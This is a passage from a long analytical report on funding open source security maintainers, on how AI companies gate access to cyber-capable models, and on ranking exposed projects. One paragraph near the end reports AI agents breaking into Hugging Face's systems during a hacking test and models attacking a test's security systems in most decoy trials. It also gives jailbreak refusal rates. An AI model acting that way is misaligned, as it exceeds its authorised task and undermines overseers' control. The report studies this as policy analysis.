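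The Sovereign Tech Agency's staff and outside experts judge proposals on how much other software uses the technology, how many sectors rely on it, how underfunded it is, the public interest, the planned work and the applicants' expertise. The underfunding criterion should favour neglected projects. But contracts start at €50,000, and the agency pays in stages as the project completes agreed milestones. That might be too much work for a maintainer with a full-time job elsewhere. By late 2024 the agency had received more than 500 proposals and funded 60 technologies, or roughly one for every eight proposals.

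The agency also pays for audits through OSTIF. In the latest round it spent $642,000, and the auditors reported 66 findings with some effect on security. The projects fixed all 27 that were of medium severity or worse and 95% of the minor ones. The cost was about $9,700 per finding, which is high compared with what models now charge for candidate findings, but these findings had been checked and nearly all led to fixes. The auditors also left tests that keep running. For LLVM, a toolkit for building programming languages, they repaired the automatic fuzzing and extended it from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines of code.

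In 2025 the Sovereign Tech Agency tried paying maintainers directly through fellowships for six of them, as it explains in *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*. One recipient, the Python developer hugovk, lists 901 proposed code changes under "Arbitrary statistics" in *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*.

### The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund

GitHub's fund, which started in November 2024, gives smaller sums to more projects. Each project gets $10,000. GitHub pays $6,000 during a three-week sprint, then $2,000 after a security check at six months and another $2,000 after a check at twelve months. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, the sprint covers the basics of open source security, then threat modelling (working out how someone might attack the project) and secure coding, and finally AI security and handling reported flaws. Maintainers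 can also ask GitHub's security staff questions throughout the year.

GitHub valued the payment at about $500 per hour, which implies about 20 hours of work. The hourly rate is generous, but the payment covers only half a working week and can't replace a salary.

Maintainers apply to join the programme, and GitHub has described the projects it chooses as important and fast-growing. GitHub invited OpenClaw, an AI agent project, because it was the fastest-growing project on the site. After the first two sessions, GitHub said it also wanted more people who maintain critical dependencies alone. The first three sessions included 138 projects and paid $1.38 million in grants. A fourth added 50 projects, bringing the totals to 188 projects and about $1.9 million by August 2026.

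GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* reports that the first 138 projects issued 191 CVE records and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. The figure for leaked keys is more persuasive, since cancelling one would have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM. The CVE count is ambiguous because it rises both when a project finds more flaws and when it discloses them more openly. GitHub also reports that 99% of projects in the third session finished with its core security features turned on, but this mostly measures use of its own products. Maintainers fixed about 500 more scanner alerts in the six months before the report, so some evidently continued the work after their sprint. GitHub gives no figures for similar projects that didn't take part.

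### Cash and credits in 2026

On 17 March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which should help maintainers sort and fix the flaws that AI tools report. The sum is nearly as much as Alpha-Omega gave out in the previous three years. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He wanted OpenSSF's staff to help overworked maintainers process the reports.

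Three weeks later Anthropic announced $4 million in donations, with $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. The $2.5 million may be Anthropic's share of the March grant rather than new money. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, so the March donors were five corporate groups, and AWS gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the $12.5 million total. If the others gave the same amount, Anthropic's share was also $2.5 million. If that is the money it announced in April, the two announcements add up to $14 million in cash rather than $16.5 million.

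Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, 25 times the amount it gave in cash. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the credits cover the launch partners, which include Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, as well as more than 40 other organisations. Individual maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme. GitHub's fund also consists mostly of credits. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced $5.5 million in "Azure credits and funding", and offered each project in the fourth session $10,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. For 50 projects, that comes to $500,000 in cash and $5 million in credits, which add up to the $5.5 million announced.

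A volunteer can't use credits to pay rent, replace a day's wages or hire a second maintainer, and can spend them only on the donor's own service. A small project may not need many credits either. After they run out, Mythos Preview costs $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $125 per million it writes. Suppose the image library is 200,000 tokens long. Having the model read it 50 times and write a million tokens of analysis would cost $375. If that produces twelve good reports and each takes the library's author four hours to check, fix and release, she has 48 hours of work, which would cost $4,800 at $100 an hour. The hours and the wage are guesses, but her time would cost more than the model even if that total were several times too high.

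Credits are worth much more to a project that already pays people. Drupal's team used Anthropic's tools alongside its grant, and Farriss says the tools led to several of its findings. A large project that would otherwise have bought the same computing can spend the savings on staff. A maintainer with no free time may not use the credits, and using them would most likely produce a longer list of repairs.

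### Has funding prevented failures?

The programmes have shown that funding gets flaws fixed, but not that it prevents disasters. Their published results are nearly all counts of activity, such as grants made, flaws fixed and scans turned on. Sharratt, writing for the Sovereign Tech Agency in *Measuring the impact of our investments*, acknowledges a significant gap in measuring outcomes. A talk at a 2026 developer conference, listed in Calendify's *Funding the FOSS Ecosystem*, was about funders' difficulty in showing results beyond individual stories.

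OpenSSL's staff has grown, but there is no before-and-after comparison of its failures. It hasn't had another flaw as serious as Heartbleed, but it had only had one before, and AI tools were still finding flaws in it in 2026.

It is hard to tell whether the funding works, partly because serious failures are rare. If one important project in 500 had a serious failure each year, GitHub's 188 projects would have about one every two and a half years even if the training did nothing. A clean record since 2024 would therefore be very little evidence that the fund works. Comparing funded projects with all others wouldn't be a reliable test either, because funders choose unusually important projects, and maintainers who find time to apply may be better organised than those who don't.

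A fairer test would compare projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly missed it. The Sovereign Tech Agency has hundreds of unsuccessful proposals to draw on. Researchers could track both groups on outcomes common enough to measure, such as how long a project takes to fix a reported flaw or how many people can publish a release. The Atlantic Council suggests that OpenSSF's Scorecard, which automatically rates projects' security practices, could support this kind of research.

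### Maintainers who don't want the money

Some volunteers would turn the money down, including the unpaid maintainers in Tidelift's survey who didn't want pay. Hafiz and Ahamed recount a meeting at which maintainers of critical projects said they had set out to solve a problem, not to make something critical or even popular, and that the security duties came later. Payment can turn a hobby into a second job with deadlines and reports. Several maintainers in GitHub's programme said that more than three weeks would have been too much, even at $500 an hour.

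Some developers also care where the money comes from. Linux Magazine notes that developers who would refuse funding from a business might accept it from the CII, because they saw the Linux Foundation as fairly neutral. Others may want the pay but object to the terms. For example, a maintainer might happily take $10,000 to fix a backlog but not to write monthly reports. Funders can accommodate both groups by paying through a neutral body and asking for less paperwork.

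Neither change would help with a maintainer who wants to keep the project as a hobby. Funders can then leave the project alone or pay someone else to check reports and prepare fixes. Hiring someone still takes some of the maintainer's time, because a stranger's patches need review. After the xz backdoor, maintainers also have good reason to be careful about whom they trust to do more than submit patches.

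## How AI companies decide who gets restricted cyber models

A maintainer who doesn't want a grant may still want a better tool for checking her code. The strongest tools are the hardest to get, and the AI companies that build them decide who qualifies. A 2025 policy framework describes how they might choose.

### The differential access framework

Differential access means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. When this framework appeared, AI companies mostly decided whether to restrict a capability by asking how someone might misuse it, and seldom asked whether important defenders could use it safely. Restriction doesn't stop every attacker, because some can steal a model, build their own, or download a free one that is slightly weaker. Defenders face these attacks without comparable tools if the company has turned them away too. The framework's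 term for this is "offensive overhang".

A company can take one of three approaches, depending on how dangerous the model is:

- **Promote Access** is for low-risk models. The company makes them widely available and encourages defenders to use them, for example with subsidies.
- **Manage Access** is for riskier models. The company checks who its users are and lets trusted ones do more.
- **Deny by Default** is for models that could give a small criminal group the skills of a state. Only a few carefully checked defenders get in.

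The company can judge a model's danger on a UK AI Security Institute scale that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). It uses the model's highest grade in any area, so a model that excels at finding flaws in code still needs tight rules even if it is poor at everything else.

The company then assesses possible users on two axes. Criticality is how much other software, or how many essential services, depend on them. Maturity is how good their security is and how readily they can put the tools to use. Nobody should get an advanced model without meeting four baseline criteria:

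1. reasonably good security and no history of malicious behaviour
2. no major regulatory violations, and proof of following existing security standards
3. a way to oversee how the model is used and respond to threats
4. a record of resolving security incidents.

Two groups come first. Keystone defenders, such as Apple and Microsoft, are both critical and mature. Low-maturity critical actors, such as many power and water companies, lack the staff or security practice to use the tools. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, come next because they can find flaws in other people's software, though they are less critical themselves.

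Suppose an AI company assessed the image library's author this way. It would judge criticality by her revenue, her number of users and how much other software depends on her code. She has no revenue and doesn't know who her users are. But a water utility and perhaps thousands of other organisations run her code, so she would score high if the company could trace the dependencies.

She would do worse on the baseline. She has never attacked anyone or broken a regulation, but she has no certificate to prove she follows a security standard. She has no system for overseeing a model, and if nobody has ever reported a flaw in her library, she has no record of resolving one. She may be a very careful programmer and still fail, because the criteria assume an organisation with departments and paperwork. She also has few free evenings to learn the tools.

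That makes her a low-maturity critical actor, so she belongs in the first group to be helped, provided she gets support. The framework describes that support in detail only for energy companies. AI companies would give the tools to the equipment makers and security firms that serve power companies, since power companies often can't run the tools themselves. For open source, the framework relies mainly on outside researchers who look for flaws in widely used libraries, although in one scenario open source developers also get early access to an agent that finds flaws.

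An intermediary can hold the model for people who may fail the baseline, so insisting on the baseline does not conflict with giving those people priority. This works better for a power company than for a maintainer, because a security firm under contract can often change the company's systems, whereas a researcher can only send the maintainer a report and wait for her to release a fix. Researchers are also numerous and hard to supervise, so under the framework they would be among the first to lose access if a much more dangerous model appeared, and the image library could lose their help when it most needed it.

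### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was close to Deny by Default. Eleven organisations joined Project Glasswing at launch: three large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four companies best known for hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security vendors (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Most of the eleven are clear examples of keystone defenders. At the same time, Anthropic added about 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and they could use the model on open source code as well as their own.

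Members agreed to share what they learned as far as they were able, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Open source maintainers took part mainly through foundations such as the Linux Foundation, while individuals had to apply separately. Anthropic preferred this, probably because foundations have the maturity that a lone maintainer lacks, with staff who can sign a contract, protect an account and sort findings. Foundations also know their own projects, but the image library belongs to no foundation, so nobody in the programme had a particular reason to bring it up.

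On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

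Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes selecting organisations by whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test considers only criticality, so a small library could pass it if an attack could harm enough people. However, each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, so an organisation's security maturity still affected its access. Anthropic said that later expansions would prioritise maintainers of critical open source software, among others.

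Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. If the total were only 200,000, the 200 or so Glasswing members in June would be one in a thousand. This ratio understates the programme's reach, because a fix in Apple's or Microsoft's code also protects people outside the programme. It is a better guide to how many small projects could use the model themselves.

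### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's initial approach was closer to Manage Access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Two months later, OpenAI added tiers that gave more powerful capabilities to users who passed stronger identity checks. Users in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower rollout.

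OpenAI now runs Trusted Access as part of Daybreak, a programme for defenders that it launched in May. In August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI screens requests to its public models with automated filters and also trains the models to refuse some requests. At launch, Blue gave users GPT-5.6 Sol, then the main public model, without the filters. Red also gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often.

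OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login check or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue's small gain over the public version on these requests matters less to a maintainer than to someone hired to attack systems, because OpenAI designed Blue for reviewing code, triaging reports and checking patches, which the test didn't cover.

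Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading AI companies' models.

OpenAI requires individuals who want Blue to be at least 18, have a paid plan and complete an identity check. They also need a physical security key, which is a small device that proves who is logging in, and a second sign-in method, and they must give up password login for the account. These requirements are reasonable for a tool that can help with break-ins, and the key costs far less than an audit. But the steps take an evening for a maintainer who has perhaps two free evenings a week, and completing them doesn't guarantee approval.

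OpenAI also reaches defenders through security and consulting firms, including Accenture, IBM, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, which can use its models in their products and in work for clients. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the firm keeps access to the model and the client gets the resulting work. The water utility might get help this way from a security firm it already pays, but the programmer has no such supplier.

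OpenAI's $1 billion commitment gives priority to defenders with few resources, including those who protect water systems, community banks and open source software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that maintainers can register their interest in access, training and technical assistance.

### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now sell a safeguarded version of their strongest public model to anyone, and offer weaker safeguards to people they have vetted. Anthropic adopted this arrangement on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after rating it the first of its models to reach a "Critical" level of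 cyber capability. It has since added GPT-6.2 Astra.

In October, Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants in three tiers. The table compares Anthropic's rules as of early December with OpenAI's as of late November.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Newest models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Triaging and validating flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 |
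| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Same |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, triaging flaws, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

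Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allows maintainers, like any other users, to have the public models review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without joining any tier. The safeguards are more likely to interrupt attempts to prove that a flaw is real. The programmer could ask Fable 5.2 to read her library, and it might well point out the missing size check. If she then asked for an image file that exploited the mistake, the filters might block the request, and she would have reason to apply for Defense Access.

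To apply as an individual, she needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may be asked for a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, and if it rejects her, she can reapply after a week. Approval would let her use Mythos 5.2 on her own code and for independent research into flaws that she reports privately. She would still pay for her usage. Mythos 5 launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, well under half the price of Mythos Preview. At that price, the scan of her library that would have cost $375 in April would cost $150.

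Anthropic began with a much narrower programme than OpenAI, but it now lets an unpaid maintainer use its newest model with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI doesn't. At OpenAI, individuals can't apply for Red, and Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that a small group of testers would get Astra for advanced security work first, followed by Blue users. In late November it was still working on access for Blue users.

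Organisations face stricter conditions. Even for Defense Access, they must confirm that they replace API keys (passwords that let programs use the model) every seven days and require staff to log in with a second proof of identity. From 15 December Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of professional skill, such as certificates or published research. By default Anthropic keeps records of what members do with the model so it can look for misuse.

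Anthropic chose organisations for Glasswing whose failure would hurt the most people. In the new programme, it instead considers who the applicants are, what security work they do and how well they protect their accounts. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify an organisation for the top tier, and most organisations that run it belong in Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier without reapplying for the models they already use.

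This probably helps the programmer in one way, because she doesn't have to prove that her library is critical, which she would struggle to do for a funder like Alpha-Omega. But the maintainer of a library used in ten thousand products now has to apply on the same terms as the maintainer of one used in ten, and may never do so, because a programme that takes applications will tend to help people who hear about it and have time to fill in forms.

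### Limits by country

A maintainer's location or nationality has already affected access once. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

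Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Selected US organisations got it first, with government approval, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners in the US and abroad, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

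Neither company's programme rules list excluded countries. In the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's reasons for turning an organisation down included the laws where it operates, the risk that someone would divert the model to other uses, and the risk that a government would compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By December it had removed these reasons from the page, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they still apply.

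Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which gives the government some influence over which foreign organisations get access. Individuals can't apply for that tier, but politics may still affect which models they can use. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, American maintainers could have kept Fable 5 while a Finnish one like Lasse Collin, who maintains xz, lost it. Anthropic now asks individuals who apply to its verification programme for a government photo ID, such as a passport, which might make it easier to enforce a similar order against foreign maintainers alone.

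### The arguments for restriction and for wider access

Anthropic argued in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some of them might not be careful. Neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had a reliable way to block misuse. It therefore gave the model to the organisations that protect the most widely used systems, so that they could fix as much as possible before similar models arrived. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts, but even a short one has some value if the organisations use it to repair widely used software.

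By August Anthropic had refined the argument in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which attributes most of the danger to direct use of the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only a suggested patch gets much less that could help with an attack. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside a scanning product for business customers and began working with security firms to build it into theirs. It also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open source projects with scanning and repairs.

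*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, made the opposite case. "Attackers will not wait," OpenAI wrote, and they don't need the best model to do harm, since cheaper ones already help with phishing and malware. It argued that confining the strongest tools to a small group would leave most defenders to face these attacks without them. Instead of unrestricted release, OpenAI proposed "controlled acceleration", under which more powerful tools come with stricter vetting and closer monitoring, and the company can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't run the models themselves, so OpenAI planned to reach them through intermediaries.

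Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions were further apart in April than they are now. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as converging on selective access. In September, OpenAI withheld Astra's advanced cyber abilities from most of its own verified defenders, even though attackers were no more likely to wait than in April. The companies seem to agree that a dangerous enough model should go to a small group first, but they disagreed about whether last spring's models were that dangerous.

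Much also depends on how well the safeguards on public versions work. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with attacks, the model refused 91.5% of the attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model should catch some of the rest, but a patient attacker can try many times. If the safeguards were close to perfect, giving everyone the public version would do little harm, though defenders would still need exceptions for legitimate work that looks like an attack.

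Restricting access to a few large organisations protects other people only if the fixes reach them. When Microsoft repairs Windows, it can send the update directly to its customers. For the image library, a member of the programme has to think of scanning it, and the programmer then has to deal with the result. Wider access, however, assumes that small defenders will apply, pay and find the time, and many volunteers won't. On balance, OpenAI's argument fits the programmer's situation better, because wider access at least gives her the choice, but neither company can give her more hours by changing its access rules.

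Companies also have reason to demand maturity from honest users, because a model may attack systems it was not asked to attack. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later built decoy targets to see whether models would attack the test's security systems instead of doing the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but OpenAI still advises people who use its cyber models to run them in isolated environments and monitor what they do. A maintainer whose only laptop stores the passwords for publishing her library would struggle to follow that advice. Giving her checked findings or a ready-made isolated workspace would be safer than giving her the model alone.

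The companies have commercial interests on both sides of this argument. Each sells the models it restricts, and wider access brings in more customers. They also decide which security firms get the best tools and can therefore offer the best service. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best home for large projects like Glasswing. In December it still reserved the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it saw activity that broke its policies.

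## Ranking projects by exposure, and which ones the programmes reached

Application rules like Anthropic's and OpenAI's help the maintainers who apply. An AI company or funder that wants to help the rest has to choose among millions of projects, most of them unknown to its staff. Several rankings exist, but they mostly measure a project's importance, whereas exposure depends on both how much harm a project's failure would do and how likely that failure is.

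### The criticality score

The best-known ranking comes from OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security body. Its criticality score gives each project a number from 0 to 1, using a formula by the programmer Rob Pike:

C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ [αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))]

S is the project's value on one of ten inputs, such as its number of contributors. T is a ceiling, and any value at or above it gets the full score for that input. The weight α sets how much the input counts. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The formula adds the weighted results and divides the total by the sum of the weights, 8.5. The last two columns below use invented values for the image library.

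| Input | Weight | Ceiling | Image library | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 2 | −0.23 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Organisations they belong to | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Code changes per week, last year | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Releases, last year | 0.5 | 26 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Issues closed, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.08 |
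| Issues updated, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Comments per issue, last 90 days | 1 | 15 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mentions in notes on code changes | 2 | 500,000 | 200 | 0.81 |

The library's results add up to a little over 2.8, which gives a score of about 0.33. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, scores 0.99 in the Securing Critical Projects WG's *Criticality Score*, the page on which an OpenSSF working group explains the formula. (The sample calculation in the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* divides by 9.5 by mistake, so its sample project should score 0.94 and not 0.84.)

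The score is a poor guide to who needs help because it rises with the number of contributors. The working group reasons that many contributors are a sign of an important project, which is often true. But if nine programmers from four other organisations joined the image library and nothing else changed, the library would be much less likely to fail, and its score would still rise from 0.33 to 0.44. If its mentions instead rose from 200 to 20,000, the score would reach only 0.42.

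The count of mentions also only roughly measures how many users a project has. OpenSSF (2022) acknowledges that the score can count only open-source dependents. The contractor's billing portal is proprietary, so neither it nor the water utility adds to the library's score. The working group's published lists also cover only projects on GitHub.

### Counting what companies use

The census by the Linux Foundation and Harvard University instead ranks libraries by how often they appear in scans of companies' own applications, with separate lists for JavaScript packages and for libraries that applications use directly. It can therefore count proprietary software like the billing portal, if the contractor is a customer of one of the scanning firms that supply the data.

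Its weakness is a bias towards older projects. The previous edition, Census II, warned that scan and audit data have this bias because companies chose many of their components years before anyone scanned them. When OpenSSF compared Census II with the criticality score, their rankings differed enough to suggest that a general formula for criticality would be very hard to write. The grant programme Alpha-Omega used both as a starting point.

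Neither method handles copied code well. Programmers working in C, the language of much old system software, often copy a library's source files into their product, which leaves no entry for a scanner to follow. Google's published source code for its Nest home devices includes a copy of dnsmasq, a small program that helps devices join a network and find websites. Its maintainer, Kelley, writes in that copy's documentation that he has no employer and no regular pay for the work.

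*The mismeasure of open source* (2026), whose author has supplied data to most of the current rankings, explains how inaccurate counts of dependents and downloads can be. A C compression library inside every web browser might have a few dozen recorded dependents, while a tiny JavaScript helper has tens of thousands. One source listed curl at ten thousand downloads a year, although it has some twenty billion installations. Most rankings also treat missing data as zero, which makes unmeasured projects look unused.

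Some projects are left out before scoring starts. The Core Infrastructure Initiative's 2015 census covered only packages that enough Debian users had reported installing, which excluded sudo. The census gave xz 6 points out of 13, which put it in row 254. Nine years later, xz was the target of an elaborate takeover.

### Counting the people behind a project

The usual measure of a project's dependence on a few people is its bus factor, the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would stall it. Nobody can observe that directly, so most tools estimate it from who wrote the code. The estimate can be too low, as with curl, which gets a bus factor of one because Daniel Stenberg wrote more than half of the changes, even though dozens of other people are active. It can also be too high, because a project that had eighty contributors in 2012 and has one exhausted person today still looks healthy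 in GitHub's lifetime totals.

Funding is just as hard to measure from outside. According to *The mismeasure of open source*, the most common way to fund a critical project is for a company to employ the maintainer, but this doesn't appear in any file that a program can collect. A ranking can therefore mark a salaried team as unfunded and count a barely used donation button as support.

CVE records are a poor guide to risk too, since they mostly reflect how hard people have looked for vulnerabilities. OpenSSL has many CVEs because researchers examine it constantly, while a C program that nobody has checked since 2014 may have none. OpenSSF's Scorecard bases its scores partly on whether a project has turned on certain GitHub features, so a project that reviews changes carefully by email can score worse than a weekend experiment that has them turned on.

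These errors roughly cancel out for ordinary packages on GitHub, but they all lower the ranking of an old C library, which has few recorded downloads or dependents, is developed outside GitHub and rarely changes. Rankings are therefore most likely to miss a library with little visible activity and one tired maintainer.

Asking people directly would often work better than estimating a bus factor. In September 2020 a Red Hat engineer, Riccardo Schirone, wanted to discuss possible security issues in dnsmasq but couldn't reach Simon Kelley, who hadn't posted on the project's mailing list for months. In *How to contact Simon Kelley*, Schirone (2020) asked the list whether Kelley was the only person who could change the code or publish a release. A programme could ask the same two questions of every project it scans.

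### What a given kind of help is worth

Even a perfect ranking of exposure wouldn't settle who should get help first, because some exposed projects can't use the help on offer. A better measure of the value of helping a project is

value of help = harm if the project fails × (chance of failure without help − chance with help)

All the figures in the next table are invented. Harm is in arbitrary units and the chances are for one year.

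| Project and help | Harm | Chance before | Chance after | Gain | Cost | Gain per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed kernel, scan | 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4.0 | $20,000 | 2.0 |
| One-person library, scan only | 60 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.6 | $1,000 | 6.0 |
| One-person library, scan and paid fixer | 60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7.2 | $60,000 | 1.2 |

Before anyone helps, the library is more exposed than the kernel (the core of an operating system), with an expected harm of 60 × 0.20 = 12 against the kernel's 10. But the kernel's staff can turn a scan's findings into fixes, so a scan is worth 4 there. The library's maintainer can deal with very few findings, so a scan alone is worth 0.6. A programme that offers only scans should start with the kernel.

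Paying someone to write the library's fixes raises the gain to 7.2 and reverses the order. The gain rises because the maintainer can now use the help, not because the library has become more important.

Cost can reverse the order again. At $60,000 for a scan and a year of a fixer's time, the library gains 1.2 per $10,000 while the kernel gains 2.0. If one fixer could do as much good in each of five similar libraries, the cost per library, including its scan, would fall to $12,800, and the gain per $10,000 would rise to about 5.6. The ranking therefore depends largely on whether a fixer can move between projects without losing too much time learning each one's code.

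The library's cheap scan has the best ratio in the table, and a funder with $21,000 should probably scan both projects. But the scan leaves 11.4 of the library's 12 points of expected harm in place, and a second scan wouldn't remove much more. If the finder publishes a flaw after 90 days and nobody has written a fix, the scan might even raise the library's chance of failure to 0.22, adding 1.2 points of expected harm.

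Nobody has measured these chances for a real project. Rankings like the criticality score give a rough idea of harm, and the bus factor gives a weak indication of the chance of failure, but no ranking estimates how much a given kind of help would lower that chance.

One recent case suggests that the fall can be small in a project that already gets plenty of attention. At the curl project's request, Anthropic's free scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent it 45 reports on 5 November. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg works on curl full time, and many other people were already scanning it. A first scan of a neglected library might find far worse flaws, with nobody free to fix them.

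### Ten projects that Anthropic has named

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open source software. By 2 November it had reported flaws to 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026), up from the 281 that the Atlantic Council counted in June. Anthropic withholds a project's name until the deadline for a private fix has passed, so only 48 of the 680 appear by name in the public records. Ten of those 48 are listed below, with the people who maintain them and their main source of funding.

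| Project | What it does | Who maintains it | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Core of the operating system | Thousands of contributors | Salaries from many companies |
| PostgreSQL | Database | An international group of developers | Salaries from several companies |
| OpenSSL | Encryption | A small paid team | Support contracts |
| wolfSSL | Encryption, often in small devices | A company of the same name | Licences and support |
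| ClamAV | Virus scanner | Cisco | Cisco |
| Firecracker | Isolates programs on shared servers | Amazon Web Services | Amazon Web Services |
| DHIS2 | Health data system for governments | University of Oslo | Public and aid grants |
| jq | Filters and converts data | Volunteers | No large public funder |
| libexpat | Reads XML, a common data format | Sebastian Pipping, with helpers | City of Munich, until about January 2027 |
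| dnsmasq | Connects devices to networks | Simon Kelley, largely alone | A grant from Nominet |

Seven of the ten have regular paid developers. That proportion means little, because the ten aren't a random sample of the 48, which probably lean towards projects that had the capacity to respond. The other three, jq, libexpat and dnsmasq, disprove the simplest criticism, that Anthropic scanned only software with a company behind it.

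Health ministries in dozens of countries, many in Africa and Asia, use DHIS2. Few of them would be likely candidates for early access to a restricted model, but they can still install the fix that came out of the scan.

#### libexpat

Pipping maintained libexpat in his spare time for much of the past ten years. Anthropic's scan found that a specially built XML file could make the library write outside its own memory. In *What a rewrite of libexpat needs* and earlier posts on the same blog, Pipping credits Anthropic, an engineer at Trail of Bits and a volunteer with reporting and fixing the flaw. The fix came out in version 2.8.2 along with twelve other fixes. By then Pipping had put the project on a "security vacation", and it accepted no new reports until 1 August.

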